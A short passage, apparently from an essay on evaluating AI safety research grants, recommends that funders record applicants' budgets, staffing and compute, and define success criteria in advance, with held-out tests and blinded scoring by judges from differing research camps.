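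The funder should record applicants' total budgets from all sources, numbers of senior and junior staff, GPU-hours, and where new staff worked before, whether or not the applicants won funding. Knowing where new staff came from shows how much of a new group's output came at the expense of an old one. Without the other data, the funder can't tell whether a disappointing group lacked supervisors, compute or good ideas.

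Finally, the funder should define success in writing before the work begins. A project to reduce deception might specify the tests, the size of improvement and the larger model on which the improvement must also appear. An outside team would then run a test the group hasn't seen. A theoretical project might specify the definition it hopes to establish or the assumption it hopes to remove. Because researchers disagree about which kind of result matters more, the funder should ask judges from each side to score the results without knowing who produced them or how large the grant was. It should keep the two sides' scores separate to see whether returns diminish by both standards or only one.
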